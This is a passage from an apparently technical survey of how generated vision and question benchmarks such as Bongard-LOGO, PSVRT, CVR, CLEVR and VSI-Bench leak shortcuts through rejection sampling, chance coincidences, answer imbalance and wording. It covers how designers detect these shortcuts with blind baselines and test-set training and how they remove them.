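SPHINX keeps the settings of its motifs within a legal range with a "clamp", which normally means moving any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Clamping avoids rejection but piles values up at the limits. For example, if a size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 and the legal range is 2 to 8, a fifth of the motifs end up at exactly 2 and another fifth at exactly 8. This gives no clue to the answer if it happens in the same way for right and wrong answers. But if right answers need smaller motifs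 than wrong ones to fit on the tile, their upper limit is lower, and a motif at exactly that limit is very probably part of a right answer.

### How rejection creates a cue

To see when rejection does harm, let *y* be the label of an image and *z* the value of a nuisance variable, as before. Let *a*(*z*, *y*) be the acceptance rate, meaning the probability that an image with this label and this value passes the test. By Bayes' rule, the nuisance variable is distributed among the accepted images as

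p(z | y, accepted) = p(z | y) a(z, y) / Σ p(z′ | y) a(z′, y),

where the sum runs over all values z′. The denominator is the overall acceptance rate for images with label y, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. So p(z | y, accepted) is proportional to p(z | y) a(z, y). Even if z was independent of the label to begin with, it may not be afterwards.

In a hypothetical generator, small and large objects are equally common in both classes before the overlap test. The generator accepts 90% of positive images with small objects and 60% of those with large ones, perhaps because the concept needs extra strokes that overlap when the object is large. It accepts 90% of negative images at either size.

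| | Small, before | Large, before | Small, accepted | Large, accepted | Share of large objects afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 50% | 50% | 45% | 30% | 30/75 = 40% |
| Negatives | 50% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 45/90 = 50% |

The total variation distance between the two classes is 0.10, so answering "positive" for small objects and "negative" for large ones is correct 55% of the time.

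Those figures assume that the generator keeps producing images until it has accepted equal numbers of both classes. If it instead made equal numbers of candidates for each class and kept those that passed, only 45% of the accepted images would be positive, and always answering "negative" would be right about 55% of the time without considering size.

Rejection does not by itself create a shortcut. If small and large objects are proposed equally often, and the overlap test accepts 90% of the small ones and 60% of the large ones in both classes, large objects make up 40% of each class and size does not predict the label. A nuisance variable z that was independent of the label y before rejection stays independent exactly when the acceptance rate is a product of one factor that depends only on z and one that depends only on y. A designer can check this by recording how often each combination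 of y and z is accepted.

The usual fix is to choose z first and keep it, redrawing only the rest of the image until an image passes. Half the positives are then large, as are half the negatives. Large positives need 1/0.6 = 1.67 attempts on average and small ones 1.11, so a positive takes about 1.39 attempts, only slightly more than the 1.33 needed without the fix.

The repair balances only the variables that the generator keeps after a rejection. Suppose that large positives are rejected mainly when they are near the edge of the page. If the generator keeps only size, large objects become equally common in both classes, but the large positives that pass are closer to the centre than the large negatives. Size and position together therefore still help to predict the class, although size alone does not. Keeping position as well removes this cue, but some combinations, such as a large positive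 in a corner, may never pass. The designer then has to remove those combinations from both classes.

Another fix is to generate a positive and a negative of the same size as a pair and discard both if either fails. In the invented example, a small pair survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a large pair with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Large objects then make up 40% of each class, which is fewer than the designer planned, but size no longer predicts the label.

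A generator can also introduce cues without rejecting anything. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLADDER, a program that writes yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. CLADDER uses text instead of pictures, but it also relies on random generation to test a formal skill. Many of its questions ask whether a treatment makes an outcome more likely, and state the probability of the outcome with and without the treatment. Other factors may influence both, and the solver should then adjust for them. Yet on these questions it was almost always enough to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question said "increase" or "decrease", even when the text supplied as many as seven probabilities.

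CLADDER therefore seldom produced numbers for which the adjustment changes the answer, so varying the numbers at random rarely exposed the shortcut. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, answered 87% of all CLADDER questions correctly from surface features of the text. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the description of the causal structure from the questions, both of which a formal solution requires, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

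A designer could deliberately use rejection against this shortcut by having the generator discard some of the questions on which the simple comparison works, until that comparison gives the right answer only half the time. The designer would have to think of the shortcut first.

### Coincidences among twelve images

A nuisance variable that is independent of the label can still match it by chance within a single problem. Suppose a problem has six positive and six negative examples, each showing one object that is small or large with equal probability. The probability that all the positives are large and all the negatives small is (1/2)¹², and the reverse is equally likely, so size separates the two groups with probability 2/4,096 = 1/2,048. In a benchmark of 12,000 problems, this should happen about six times.

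A randomised variable separates the positives from the negatives by chance more often when it is continuous, as position is in Bongard-LOGO, because a solver can place the dividing line anywhere. If the twelve images are ordered from left to right by the position of their shape, the six positives can occupy 924 equally likely sets of places. In two of these, the positives are all on one side. The probability is 2/924 = 1/462, so horizontal position should separate the groups in about 26 of 12,000 problems. Vertical position adds about 26 more, as does every other independent measure that a solver might consider.

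A coincidence like this creates a rival rule, such as "large versus small", that fits all twelve images as well as the intended one does. The rival rule misleads the solver because the generator also chooses sizes at random in the test images, so a solver that adopts it gets half of them right. Unlike the cues that rejection creates, a coincidence does not recur from problem to problem, so a network cannot learn to use it during training.

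The effect on a score is small. Six misleading problems in 12,000 could lower a solver's accuracy by at most 0.025 percentage points. If a solver considered 20 independent continuous measures and always preferred the rival rule, about 520 problems would mislead it, and its accuracy would fall by about two percentage points.

A network trained on Bongard-LOGO may have learned to ignore size, but a person or a general-purpose model that sees a single problem may reasonably prefer a rival rule based on size. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems (OEBP) advises designers that the intended solution should be by far the simplest conceptually. Its contributors admit that they have no precise definition of this, but report that people consistently arrive at the same solution to a good problem. By that standard, a problem is bad if the intended concept is "has an acute angle" and all the positives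 happen to be large, because "large" is the simpler rule.

When size or position happens to sort all twelve images correctly, a designer can redraw the sizes or positions instead of discarding the problem, as the Bongard-Forge100k generator does. For a two-valued variable, this affects only one problem in 2,048, too few for the redrawing to create a noticeable cue. If the check also covers near misses, in which size sorts at least eleven of the twelve images correctly, the number of problems to redraw rises from about 6 to about 76 in 12,000. Near misses could mislead a network that weighs evidence, though not a solver that requires a rule without exceptions.

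## Making wrong examples that differ only in the concept

Random placement keeps position and size from revealing the answer, but it does not make the wrong examples resemble the right ones. A demonstration problem in the software library from Nie and colleagues has rectangles in its positive images and circles in its negative images. A solver could separate them by corners, straight edges or right angles, and its answers would not show which it used. If the negatives were slanted parallelograms, corners and straight edges would no longer help. Wrong examples like these, which differ from the right ones only in the concept, are called hard negatives.

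### Changing one command

The concept in a free-form Bongard-LOGO problem is a sequence of strokes, so the generator can make a hard negative by randomly changing one command in the program for the positives. The notched arrow described earlier has six strokes, one of which is a zigzag. Drawing that stroke as a plain line gives a near copy with the same outline and number of strokes, and a solver that had only noticed that the positives were arrows would accept it. Two unrelated random shapes would usually differ in both outline and number of strokes, and either difference would tell them apart.

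Changing a command's moving type alters the look of one stroke and leaves the rest in place, but changing its length or turn moves everything the turtle draws afterwards. If the arrow's second command turned the turtle 90 degrees left instead of 59, the last five strokes would rotate by 31 degrees and the turtle would stop more than half a unit from where it started, leaving the outline open.

Changing one length in a closed outline, or one turn anywhere except at the starting point, moves the end of the last stroke away from the start. If the positives are closed, a solver can therefore reject most of these near copies by looking for a gap. Few free-form problems should have this shortcut, because random strokes rarely end where they began. But changing a single command would not suit designed shapes such as trapezoids, where a closed near copy requires changes to at least two commands.

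Some changes leave the shape the same, as in the earlier example of the V. Changing the first turn in a program never alters the shape, because it only tilts the whole drawing. Both programs that Nie and colleagues print begin with "no turn", so the generator may keep that value fixed.

A negative example that nearly copies a positive one does not force the solver to learn the whole program, since noticing the one difference is enough. Suppose a third of the changes affected the stroke type and the rest affected a length or an angle. A solver that only counted the strokes of each type would accept every positive and reject a third of the negatives. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, it would be right 67% of the time without considering how the strokes fit together.

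Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a change of stroke type can be hard to see, such as when a row of tiny squares replaces a row of tiny circles. To check that their network could recognise the drawings, they trained it to identify two attributes in single images. On new images it was right 97.0% of the time for "convex" and 97.1% for "have two parts". This shows that it can recognise the overall shape of a drawing, but not that it can distinguish tiny squares from tiny circles.

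### Using other shapes as wrong examples

In the other two types of Bongard-LOGO problem, the negatives are different shapes rather than near copies. One basic problem has the concept "a fan and a trapezoid", and its negatives show other pairs of shapes. Counting the shapes therefore doesn't help, but if no negative contains a fan, a solver can succeed by looking only for a fan. Negatives that pair a fan with another shape, and others that pair a trapezoid with another shape, would force it to check for both.

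The same applies to the 97.0% score for "convex". Every triangle is convex, so convex shapes will tend to have fewer sides than concave ones unless the designer balances the number. A network can then do better than chance by choosing simple outlines. Matching each convex shape with a concave one that has the same number of sides fixes this.

### One set of images, two questions

Another approach is to ask two questions about the same images. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) tests whether networks find it harder to learn if two items are identical than to learn how they are arranged. An earlier set of 23 visual problems, SVRT, could not settle this because its images differ from problem to problem, with two shapes in some and three in others. The paper therefore introduces PSVRT, a parametric version that uses the same images for both questions.

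Each picture shows small square patterns of black and white cells on a plain background. The same-or-different question is whether at least two of the patterns are identical. The horizontal-or-vertical question is whether the patterns lie more nearly side by side or one above the other, with the dividing line at 45 degrees. The generator makes a picture in these steps:

1. It chooses one of the four combinations of answers (same or different, horizontal or vertical) with equal probability.
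2. It fills the first pattern by choosing black or white at random for each cell.
3. If the answer is "same", it adds at least one exact copy of the first pattern. If the answer is "different", it adds none.
4. It fills any remaining patterns with new designs, no two alike.
5. It places the patterns at random, with at least one background pixel between them.

The generator sets both answers independently for every picture, so knowing that the patterns are identical doesn't help predict whether they are arranged horizontally or vertically. Arrangement is the concept for one question and a nuisance variable for the other. Because both questions are asked about the same pictures, Kim and colleagues could rule out properties of the pictures, such as clutter or brightness, as the reason a network learns one question more easily.

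Ricci explained the choice of sameness in Quanta Magazine (2021) by saying that whether two things are the same is roughly the simplest question one can ask about an image that does not depend on its features. For example, two blue triangles are the same, and so are two red circles.

The generator has three parameters: the width of each pattern in pixels (item size), the width of the square that contains the patterns (image size), and the number of patterns (item number). Kim and colleagues first found a small convolutional network that learned both questions with two 4-by-4 patterns in a 60-by-60 square. They then varied one parameter at a time. For each setting, they trained the network 10 times from different random starting weights, with 20 million images per run. Because the generator kept producing new images, they measured accuracy during training without a separate test set. They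 always placed the square in the middle of a 180-by-180 image so that the same network could handle every setting.

| Parameter | Range | Horizontal or vertical | Same or different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item size | 3 to 7 pixels | learned at once | no clear effect |
| Image size | 30 to 180 pixels | learned at once | accuracy fell as size grew; more than half the runs failed above 60 |
| Item number | 2 to 6 | learned at once | accuracy fell as number grew |

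The network quickly approached 100% accuracy on the horizontal-or-vertical question in every run. On the same-or-different question, accuracy either jumped from 50% at some point in training or stayed at 50% for all 20 million images. Kim and colleagues counted a run as a failure if accuracy never passed 55%. Two larger networks, one wider and one deeper, were more accurate when they learned the same-or-different question, but they more often failed to learn it.

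### Subtraction templates

Larger patterns add far more variety than larger images do. There are 512 possible 3-by-3 patterns and about 560 trillion possible 7-by-7 ones, yet using the larger patterns did not hurt learning. Tripling the image size from 60 to 180 gives only about 90 times as many ways to place two patterns, but it made learning much less likely. These results are good evidence that the network was not memorising individual patterns.

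Kim and colleagues suggest that the network was learning "subtraction templates", which are filters with one positive region and one negative region. Each filter adds up the pixel values in the positive region and subtracts those in the negative region. Identical patterns in the two regions cancel out to zero, while different patterns usually give a nonzero result.

A template can compare any two patterns, but only if they are the right distance and direction apart. If both patterns move together, the same template still works, because a convolutional network applies its filters everywhere in the image. If only one moves, the network needs a different template. Two 4-by-4 patterns can have about 1,400 separations in a 30-pixel square, about 6,300 in a 60-pixel square and about 62,000 in a 180-pixel square. The horizontal-or-vertical question needs less precision, since a small shift rarely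 changes the answer.

Kim and colleagues present this as a working hypothesis, inferred from the parameters that made learning harder rather than from inspecting the filters. It explains the results for item size and image size but fits those for item number less well. One template should work for any number of patterns, so adding patterns should make little difference, but accuracy fell, although they describe the effect as comparatively weak.

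A further experiment supports the idea that the arrangement of the patterns was the obstacle. Kim and colleagues split each picture by hand into separate images with one pattern each, left every pattern in its original position, and passed the images through two copies of the same network. A classifier then compared the results. This system learned the same-or-different question within 5 million images at every image size. Separating the objects by hand gave it an advantage. Kim and colleagues use it to show how much that separation helps and do not present it as a solution.

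They concluded more broadly that such networks probably need something like attention or working memory to judge sameness well. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They trained ResNet-50, a much deeper network without such mechanisms that had already learned to classify photographs, on 28,000 images from each SVRT problem. It reached high accuracy on all of them, including those about sameness, though with only 1,000 images it still did worse on sameness than on spatial relations. The comparison is not exact, because they did not test PSVRT's images and the earlier training on photographs may explain part of the improvement. But it shows that the failures in PSVRT do not extend to every network of this general kind.

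### Cues that PSVRT leaves in place

Using the same pictures for both questions does not remove shortcuts from either one. In a "same" picture, any excess of white cells in one pattern is repeated in the other, whereas in a "different" picture an excess in one pattern often offsets a shortage in the other. The total number of white cells therefore tends to be further from average in "same" pictures.

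Two 4-by-4 patterns have 32 cells, of which 16 are white on average. A solver that answers "same" whenever there are at most 12 or at least 20 white cells, and "different" otherwise, is right for 45% of the "same" pictures and 78% of the "different" ones, or 62% overall. The total is always even when the patterns are identical and odd about half the time when they are not, so a solver that counts exactly and answers "same" for even totals and "different" for odd ones is right 75% of the time.

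These cues cannot explain why the network failed on sameness, because they make that question easier. A network that relied on total brightness alone could still pass the 55% accuracy threshold for having learned the task, but the successful runs averaged between about 80% and 95% over the whole of training.

The "different" patterns are also not hard negatives. The generator fills them independently, so two 4-by-4 patterns differ in about 8 of their 16 cells on average. A solver that found both patterns and compared only how many white cells each had would be right about 91% of the time with 3-by-3 patterns, 93% with 4-by-4 patterns, and 96% with 7-by-7 patterns. This may partly explain why larger patterns did not make learning harder.

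A stricter generator could make the second pattern in a "different" picture by copying the first and swapping one black cell with one white cell. The two patterns would then have equal numbers of white cells, and the total per picture would vary in the same way for "same" and "different" pictures. This would remove all of these cues, but the network would have to notice a much smaller difference.

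### Three alike and one changed

*A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2022) introduces CVR, a benchmark in which each problem shows four images and the task is to find the odd one out. Its 103 rules are built from nine basic properties and relations, including size, colour, shape, number, and whether one object is inside another. The generator chooses values for the properties that matter to the rule, uses them in three of the images, and changes them in the fourth. It varies some of the other properties at random across all four. If the rule concerns size and shape, the odd image can break it only through size or shape.

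Random variation can produce a second odd image. Suppose the rule is about size and each of the four images contains one object in one of eight equally likely colours. The chance that exactly three of the objects share a colour is 4 × 7/8³, or about 5.5%, and a solver could then reasonably choose the image with the fourth. CVR draws many properties from a continuous range, so exact matches are uncommon, but one of any four sizes or positions always stands out a little from the other three.

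To deal with this, Zerroug and colleagues gave each network a code for the rule whenever they trained it on several rules together, because the network could not otherwise know which difference counted. With the code, the network does not have to work out from the four images which property matters, so its score mainly measures whether it can apply a rule.

Zerroug and colleagues suspect that some networks solved the basic counting rule by a shortcut such as adding up all the pixels, since an image with more objects usually has more ink. A designer can't change the number of objects without changing something else. If three objects become five of the same size, the total ink grows, and if the total ink stays the same, the objects become smaller on average. The designer's only remedy is to vary the sizes so widely in all four images that neither ink nor average size reliably identifies the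 odd one.

The method was meant to make solvers reason about the relevant properties, but one result casts some doubt on whether it did. Networks that scored above 80% on a combined rule, such as one about both size and position, did worse when Zerroug and colleagues tested them on the separate rules that made it up. The networks may have learned the combination as a single visual pattern, although the change in the pictures could also have lowered their scores.

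People learned the rules from far fewer examples than the networks did. After 20 examples of each rule, they chose the right image 78.7% of the time on 45 of the rules, compared with 25% for guessing. The best network scored 45.7% after 20 examples and needed 1,000 per rule to reach 78.3%, even though it had already trained on a million unlabelled images from the benchmark. The human figure comes from 21 participants who each tried six rules, so on average fewer than three people attempted each rule.

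### Drawing the answer

*TACIT Benchmark* gives the solver a puzzle and five candidate answer images, four of them wrong. The generator makes each wrong answer by adding one fault to the correct answer. In the maze task, for example, the path may pass through a wall, break off partway, end at the wrong exit, or jump between two layers of the maze where no portal connects them. If a model repeatedly accepts paths that pass through walls but rejects broken ones, its errors show that it fails to check for walls.

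However, checking a path is easier than finding one, so a model can pick the right candidate without being able to solve the maze. The benchmark therefore has a second version of every task, in which the model sees only the puzzle and has to draw the answer. For most tasks, a guessed drawing is very unlikely to be correct. A program marks the drawing. For a maze, it finds the blue pixels, works out which squares they pass through, and checks that the path starts and ends in the right places, stays on open squares and has no gaps. It accepts any path that meets these conditions, not only the one the generator drew.

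When a model draws its answer, it can still guess on two of the ten tasks. These are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tangled loop can be undone without cutting it. The model answers them by producing a green or red badge, so a guess is right half the time.

Marking by similarity can also reject a correct answer. In one task the model is given the front, top and side views of a solid made of small cubes and has to draw the solid in three dimensions. The program compares the drawing with a stored picture and requires a similarity score of at least 0.99999, so a slightly different shade might be enough to fail. The harder puzzles are designed so that several solids can have the same three views, but the stored picture shows only one, so a model that drew another valid solid would get no credit. A program that read the cubes from the drawing and computed their three views could accept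 every valid solution.

The first release, in February 2026, included no model or human scores, so it is not yet known how much harder it is to draw the answers than to choose them, or whether the single-fault answers are as hard to reject as intended.

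## Generating questions that cannot be answered without looking

Every picture in PSVRT comes with the same question, so the wording cannot help a solver. CLEVR has about a million questions in more than 853,000 different wordings, and varied wording can contain clues to the answer. For example, a solver can guess "no" to "Is there a small green metal cylinder?" without seeing the picture, because few scenes contain such a specific object. Johnson and colleagues designed CLEVR's question generator to remove such clues. They then used blind baselines, models that receive the question but not the image, to measure the clues that remained.

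### Building a question from a scene graph

The generator works from the scene graph behind each picture. Every object in it is large or small, shiny "metal" or matte "rubber", and one of eight colours, and the graph records which objects are left of, right of, behind or in front of which others. Each question has a functional program, a series of small operations that a computer runs on the scene graph to find the answer. For "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?" the program is:

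1. Start with all the objects in the scene.
2. Keep the yellow ones.
3. Keep the spheres.
4. Check that exactly one object is left.
5. Find everything to the right of it.
6. Keep the cubes.
7. Check that exactly one object is left.
8. Return its colour.

The last step determines the question's type. About 36% of CLEVR's questions ask for an attribute, as this one does, 24% ask how many objects fit a description, and 13% ask whether any object does. The rest compare two objects or two numbers.

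To turn programs into English, Johnson and colleagues grouped the questions into 90 families. Each family has one program with blanks and, on average, four sentences with the same blanks. "How many red things are there?" comes from a sentence with blanks for colour and material, where the generator left the material empty. Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two sentences for each family and had crowd workers rephrase them. The generator also swaps in synonyms, such as "ball" for "sphere".

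Some ways of filling a template's blanks give the answer away. *CLEVR Question Generation*, the guide to the code, gives the example "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" To prevent this, the template for size questions requires the blank for the target object's size to stay empty. Another rule requires the two groups in a comparison to differ, which excludes "Are there an equal number of spheres and balls?"

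### Ill-posed and degenerate questions

Filling the blanks at random mostly produces bad questions. Johnson and colleagues illustrate two faults with "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" If several cubes are to the right of the sphere, the question is *ill-posed* because it has no single answer, so it can't be marked fairly. If the scene has only one cube, the question is *degenerate* because a solver can find the cube without considering the sphere, which makes the question easier than it looks.

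A template can be filled in too many ways for the generator to try fillings at random and discard the bad ones. A description of one object can name either of two sizes or leave size out, and likewise for the eight colours, two materials and three shapes, which gives 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 possibilities. The longest templates have 19 blanks, enough for four such descriptions and three spatial relations, or about 700 billion combinations.

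Johnson and colleagues use a depth-first search instead, which fills in one part of the question at a time and backs up as soon as a part fails. If a scene has no spheres, the search drops every question about "the sphere" at once. jcjohnson, the GitHub account of CLEVR's first author, Justin Johnson, posted a version of the script that shows the details. For the cube-and-sphere question, it works roughly like this:

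1. List the descriptions that fit exactly one object in the scene, and pick one at random, such as "the sphere".
2. For each of the four directions, list the descriptions that fit exactly one object on that side of the sphere, such as "the cube" on the right.
3. Set aside the cases where the direction makes no difference, and put back only enough of them to make up a tenth of the list.
4. Pick a case from the list, run the finished program to get the answer, and check that this answer is not already too common.
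5. If a choice fails, return to the previous one and try another option.

Because of the third step, this version of the generator deliberately lets some degenerate questions through. A solver can infer something about the scene from a non-degenerate question. If the sphere is needed to identify the cube, there must be at least one other cube that is not to the sphere's right. This does no harm when the question is about colour, but it matters when the question is about whether something exists.

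### Evening out the answers

The generator also counts how often each answer occurs within a question family and rejects a new question if its answer is already too common. Questions in the same family have similar wording, so if one answer dominated a family, a solver could recognise the wording and give that answer.

Johnson's posted script rejects a question if its answer is already more than 1.1 times as common as the second most common answer in the family, or more than five times as common as the median answer. For yes-or-no questions, the 1.1 limit is enough to keep the two answers nearly equally common. Counting questions have eleven possible answers, from 0 to 10, so the 1.1 limit only keeps the two most common answers close in frequency.

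The balancing worked poorly for counting. A GitHub user posted the distribution of answers for one counting family in the released dataset: 2,658 ones, 2,555 zeros, 1,911 twos, 579 threes, 136 fours, and 72 questions with a higher answer. Always answering "1" would be right 34% of the time. The median number of questions per answer is 52, so the five-times limit should have capped every answer at about 260 questions. CLEVR's makers replied that they had split the work between several machines, each applying the limits only to its own batch, and suspected this was the cause.

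The script's default settings support this explanation. The tally restarts every 250 images. At ten questions per image, that is 2,500 questions, or about 28 for each of the 90 families. The script also treats the median as at least 5, so any answer can occur 25 times before the five-times limit applies. In a batch of 28 questions, that limit would almost never reject a question. The 1.1 limit would still work, which fits the near tie between ones and zeros.

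An even spread of answers is hard to achieve for counting questions. Johnson and colleagues point out that these questions are about subsets of a scene's objects, so high answers are rare. They therefore designed the generator to make the distribution more even without requiring it to be uniform.

Another approach is to generate far more questions than needed, then discard some to balance the answers. Hudson (2019) did this in *GQA* with questions about real-world images, cutting more than 22 million questions to 1.7 million so that the answers within each group were more even. Strict balance can remove most of the questions, though. In the counting family from GitHub, keeping equal numbers of the answers 0 to 4 would leave 680 of the 7,911 questions, and doing the same for all nine answers that occur would leave nine.

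### What the wording still gives away

Johnson and colleagues tested two blind baselines. One always gives the most common training answer for the question's type. The other is a text-only neural network, an LSTM, which reads the question word by word and was trained on roughly 700,000 questions and their answers. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of people and of the best network that also saw the images. All figures are as published in their paper.

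| Question | Most common answer | Text-only network | Best network with images | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What size? | 50 | 50 | 87 | 97 |
| What colour? | 12 | 13 | 81 | 95 |
| What material? | 49 | 51 | 88 | 94 |
| What shape? | 33 | 33 | 85 | 94 |
| Does any object fit? | 50.2 | 61.1 | 71.1 | 96.6 |
| How many objects fit? | 34.6 | 41.7 | 52.2 | 86.7 |
| Are the two numbers equal? | 51 | 63 | 60 | 79 |
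| Is one number smaller? | 52 | 73 | 82 | 87 |
| Is one number larger? | 50 | 71 | 74 | 91 |
| All questions | 41.8 | 46.8 | 68.5 | 92.6 |

On attribute questions, the text-only network did no better than chance, which is 50% for size and material, 33.3% for shape and 12.5% for colour. The generator chose every attribute independently, so knowing that an object is a small metal cube doesn't help predict its colour.

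On existence questions, "yes" and "no" are equally common, but the text-only network still got 61.1%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the length of the description hints at the answer. A scene with six random objects has a 55% chance of containing at least one red object, a 23% chance of containing a red cube, and a 6% chance of containing a large red metal cube. Balancing "yes" and "no" across a family leaves most of the "yes" answers with short descriptions and most of the "no" answers with long ones, so a solver can do better than chance by counting attributes.

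The rule against degenerate questions probably makes this clue stronger. Suppose the question is whether there are any red cubes to the right of the sphere, and the scene has exactly one red cube. If the cube is to the right, the answer is "yes", but asking whether there is a red cube anywhere would give the same answer, so Johnson's script treats the question as degenerate and usually drops it. If the cube is to the left, the answer is "no", and the question stays because the sphere affects the answer. A description that fits only one object therefore nearly always leads to "no", and long descriptions usually fit only one object or none.

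Comparisons of two numbers have the same weakness. If a question asks whether there are fewer large red metal cubes than spheres, "yes" is a good guess, because the longer description usually fits fewer objects. Another network's score supports this explanation. That network received the image but averaged the words of the question together, which discards the information about which words describe which group. It scored about 50% on these questions, far below the network that read the words in order without the image.

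A designer could fix both problems by keeping a separate tally for each number of adjectives instead of one for the whole family.

The text-only network's scores also change how the others should be read. The best network's 52.2% on counting is only about ten points above the text-only network's score, though it is well above the 9% expected from choosing randomly among eleven answers. Two other networks with access to the images got 43.7% and 42.1%, so they had learned almost nothing about counting from the pictures. On whether two numbers are equal, the text-only network beat every network that used the images.

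### Shortcuts inside valid questions

A question that is well-posed, non-degenerate and impossible to guess without the picture can still be easier than it looks. To measure this, Johnson and colleagues define the *effective question* as the shortest version of a question's program that gives the same answer for the same scene.

The paper's example is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" From front to back, the scene has a small brown cube, a grey cylinder and a large brown cube. The question is valid because only one of the two cubes is behind the cylinder. To find its effective version, an algorithm removes the question's operations one at a time, starting with the earliest, and uses the whole scene in place of their output. Pruned questions often refer to several objects at once, so the uniqueness check now passes along whatever it receives, "behind" finds the objects behind any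 of those it is given, and the final step returns all the colours it finds.

| What the program has removed | Objects that reach the last step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | large cube | brown |
| "cylinder" | large cube | brown |
| the check for a single cylinder | large cube | brown |
| "behind" | both cubes | brown |
| "cube" | both cubes and the cylinder | brown and grey |

Without "cylinder", the program looks for anything behind any object. It finds the large cube and the cylinder, and the later "cube" operation filters out the cylinder. Without "behind", both cubes remain, but they are the same colour. Only removing "cube" changes the answer, so the effective question is "What color is the cube?", which takes four operations instead of seven. A solver could answer correctly by finding either cube, without working out which one the question meant.

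Two objects are more likely to share some attributes by chance than others. If a scene has two cubes and the generator chose their attributes independently, they have the same colour one time in eight, but the same size half the time. A question about the size of one of the cubes therefore has an even chance of being as easy as "What size is the cube?", because both cubes give the same answer.

Johnson and colleagues found that the number of operations in the original program surprisingly had no clear effect on accuracy for attribute questions, even though longer questions should need more reasoning. But every network made more mistakes as the number of operations in the effective question grew. A designer who looked only at the original length could have concluded that the networks handled long chains of reasoning well.

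Position can also provide a shortcut. One CLEVR question asks for the material of the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere. In that scene, only one purple cube is in the front half of the image, so a solver can find it without looking for the sphere. This shortcut often works because an object's position relative to another object is correlated with its position in the image. If two objects are each equally likely to be anywhere from left to right, the one further to the right is in the right half of the image three times out of four.

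Some questions about spatial relations can be answered from absolute position alone. To find them, Johnson and colleagues changed one operation in their programs so that "right" returns everything in the right half of the image, rather than the objects to the right of a reference object such as a sphere. They changed the other directions in the same way. If the answer stays the same, the question needs only absolute position.

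Johnson and colleagues then removed these questions and scored the networks on the rest. The best network had reached 93% on attribute questions with one spatial relation, but it did significantly worse on the attribute questions that remained. On counting questions, no network beat the text-only one, and on existence questions, none beat the baseline that always gives the most common answer. They concluded that these 2016 networks had not learned what the spatial words mean and were relying on position in the image.

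Both tests require the program and the scene graph. Someone writing a question about a photograph could not easily check whether a simpler question would give the same answer. In CLEVR, the check takes a few lines of code per question, and a designer could use it to discard the easy questions or report scores on them separately.

### Generated questions about real rooms

VSI-Bench, mentioned earlier for its skewed answers, pairs generated questions with existing videos of real indoor spaces. In *Thinking in Space*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 288 videos from three collections that included 3D measurements and object labels. They used the measurements and labels to fill in templates such as "How many cabinet(s) are in this room?" Seven of the eight kinds of question come from templates, and people wrote the route-planning questions by hand. The test has 5,130 questions.

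The designer of a test built from real video can choose which questions to ask but not what the rooms contain. CLEVR's generator can produce large and small spheres in any proportion, but a video of a kitchen shows a dishwasher of normal size. A rule for choosing questions can also skew the answers. VSI-Bench's counting questions leave out objects that appear only once in a room, which helps explain why the answer is so often "2".

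Guessing "2" also earns partial credit. The score for a numerical question is the share of ten tolerances larger than the relative error. The tolerances run from 5% to 50% in steps of five points. If the correct answer is 3, a guess of "2" is off by a third, which is less than four of the tolerances (35%, 40%, 45% and 50%), so it scores 0.4.

Yang and colleagues ran a blind test in which models got the questions without the videos. Six of the strongest models mostly did worse than always giving the most common answer, and GPT-4o's score fell from 34.0 to 14.5 without the video. They concluded that the video is essential, but they noted exceptions. Models estimated object sizes well without the video, and LongVILA-8B got 47.5% on counting, helped by its tendency to answer "2".

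However, a test like this measures only what a model can already guess, not what it could learn to guess. Brown and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 more questions about other rooms from the same templates and trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on the questions and their answers. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Most of the improvement may have come from learning which answers are common, although the two scores alone cannot prove that the model used the same patterns when it had the video.

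### Training on the test set

Many benchmarks have no separate training questions, so their designers cannot check for learnable patterns in this way. In November 2025, Brown and colleagues proposed using the test set itself. Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, revised in 2026, produced the gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench mentioned earlier. They randomly divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this with each part left out in turn, so every question is scored by a model that was not trained on it. For VSI-Bench, the whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU.

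| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains come from scores before rounding. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option.

MMStar is a useful comparison because its makers chose questions that require the picture. In an ordinary blind test, the untrained model scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on the multiple-choice half of VSI-Bench (25.5). Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions, so the Stress-Test found a weakness in VSI-Bench that the blind test had missed.

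These numbers are somewhat uncertain. Random division can put two questions about the same room into different parts of the data, so the model may learn facts about that room instead of general patterns. When Brown and colleagues kept each room's questions together, the gain on VSI-Bench was only slightly lower, at 17.0 points. On CV-Bench, repeated runs gave gains of about 13 to 18 points. A small gain also does not prove a benchmark is safe, since a stronger model might find patterns this one did not.

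Recent benchmarks still often rely on the ordinary blind test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave a model 522 visual tasks without the pictures, three times each. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts, which looks like luck. If each guess had a 50% chance of being right, the model would have passed about one in seven of those 67 tasks every time, or roughly ten. Some questions did give away their answers. One asked which natural process had made the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model guessed a flash flood.

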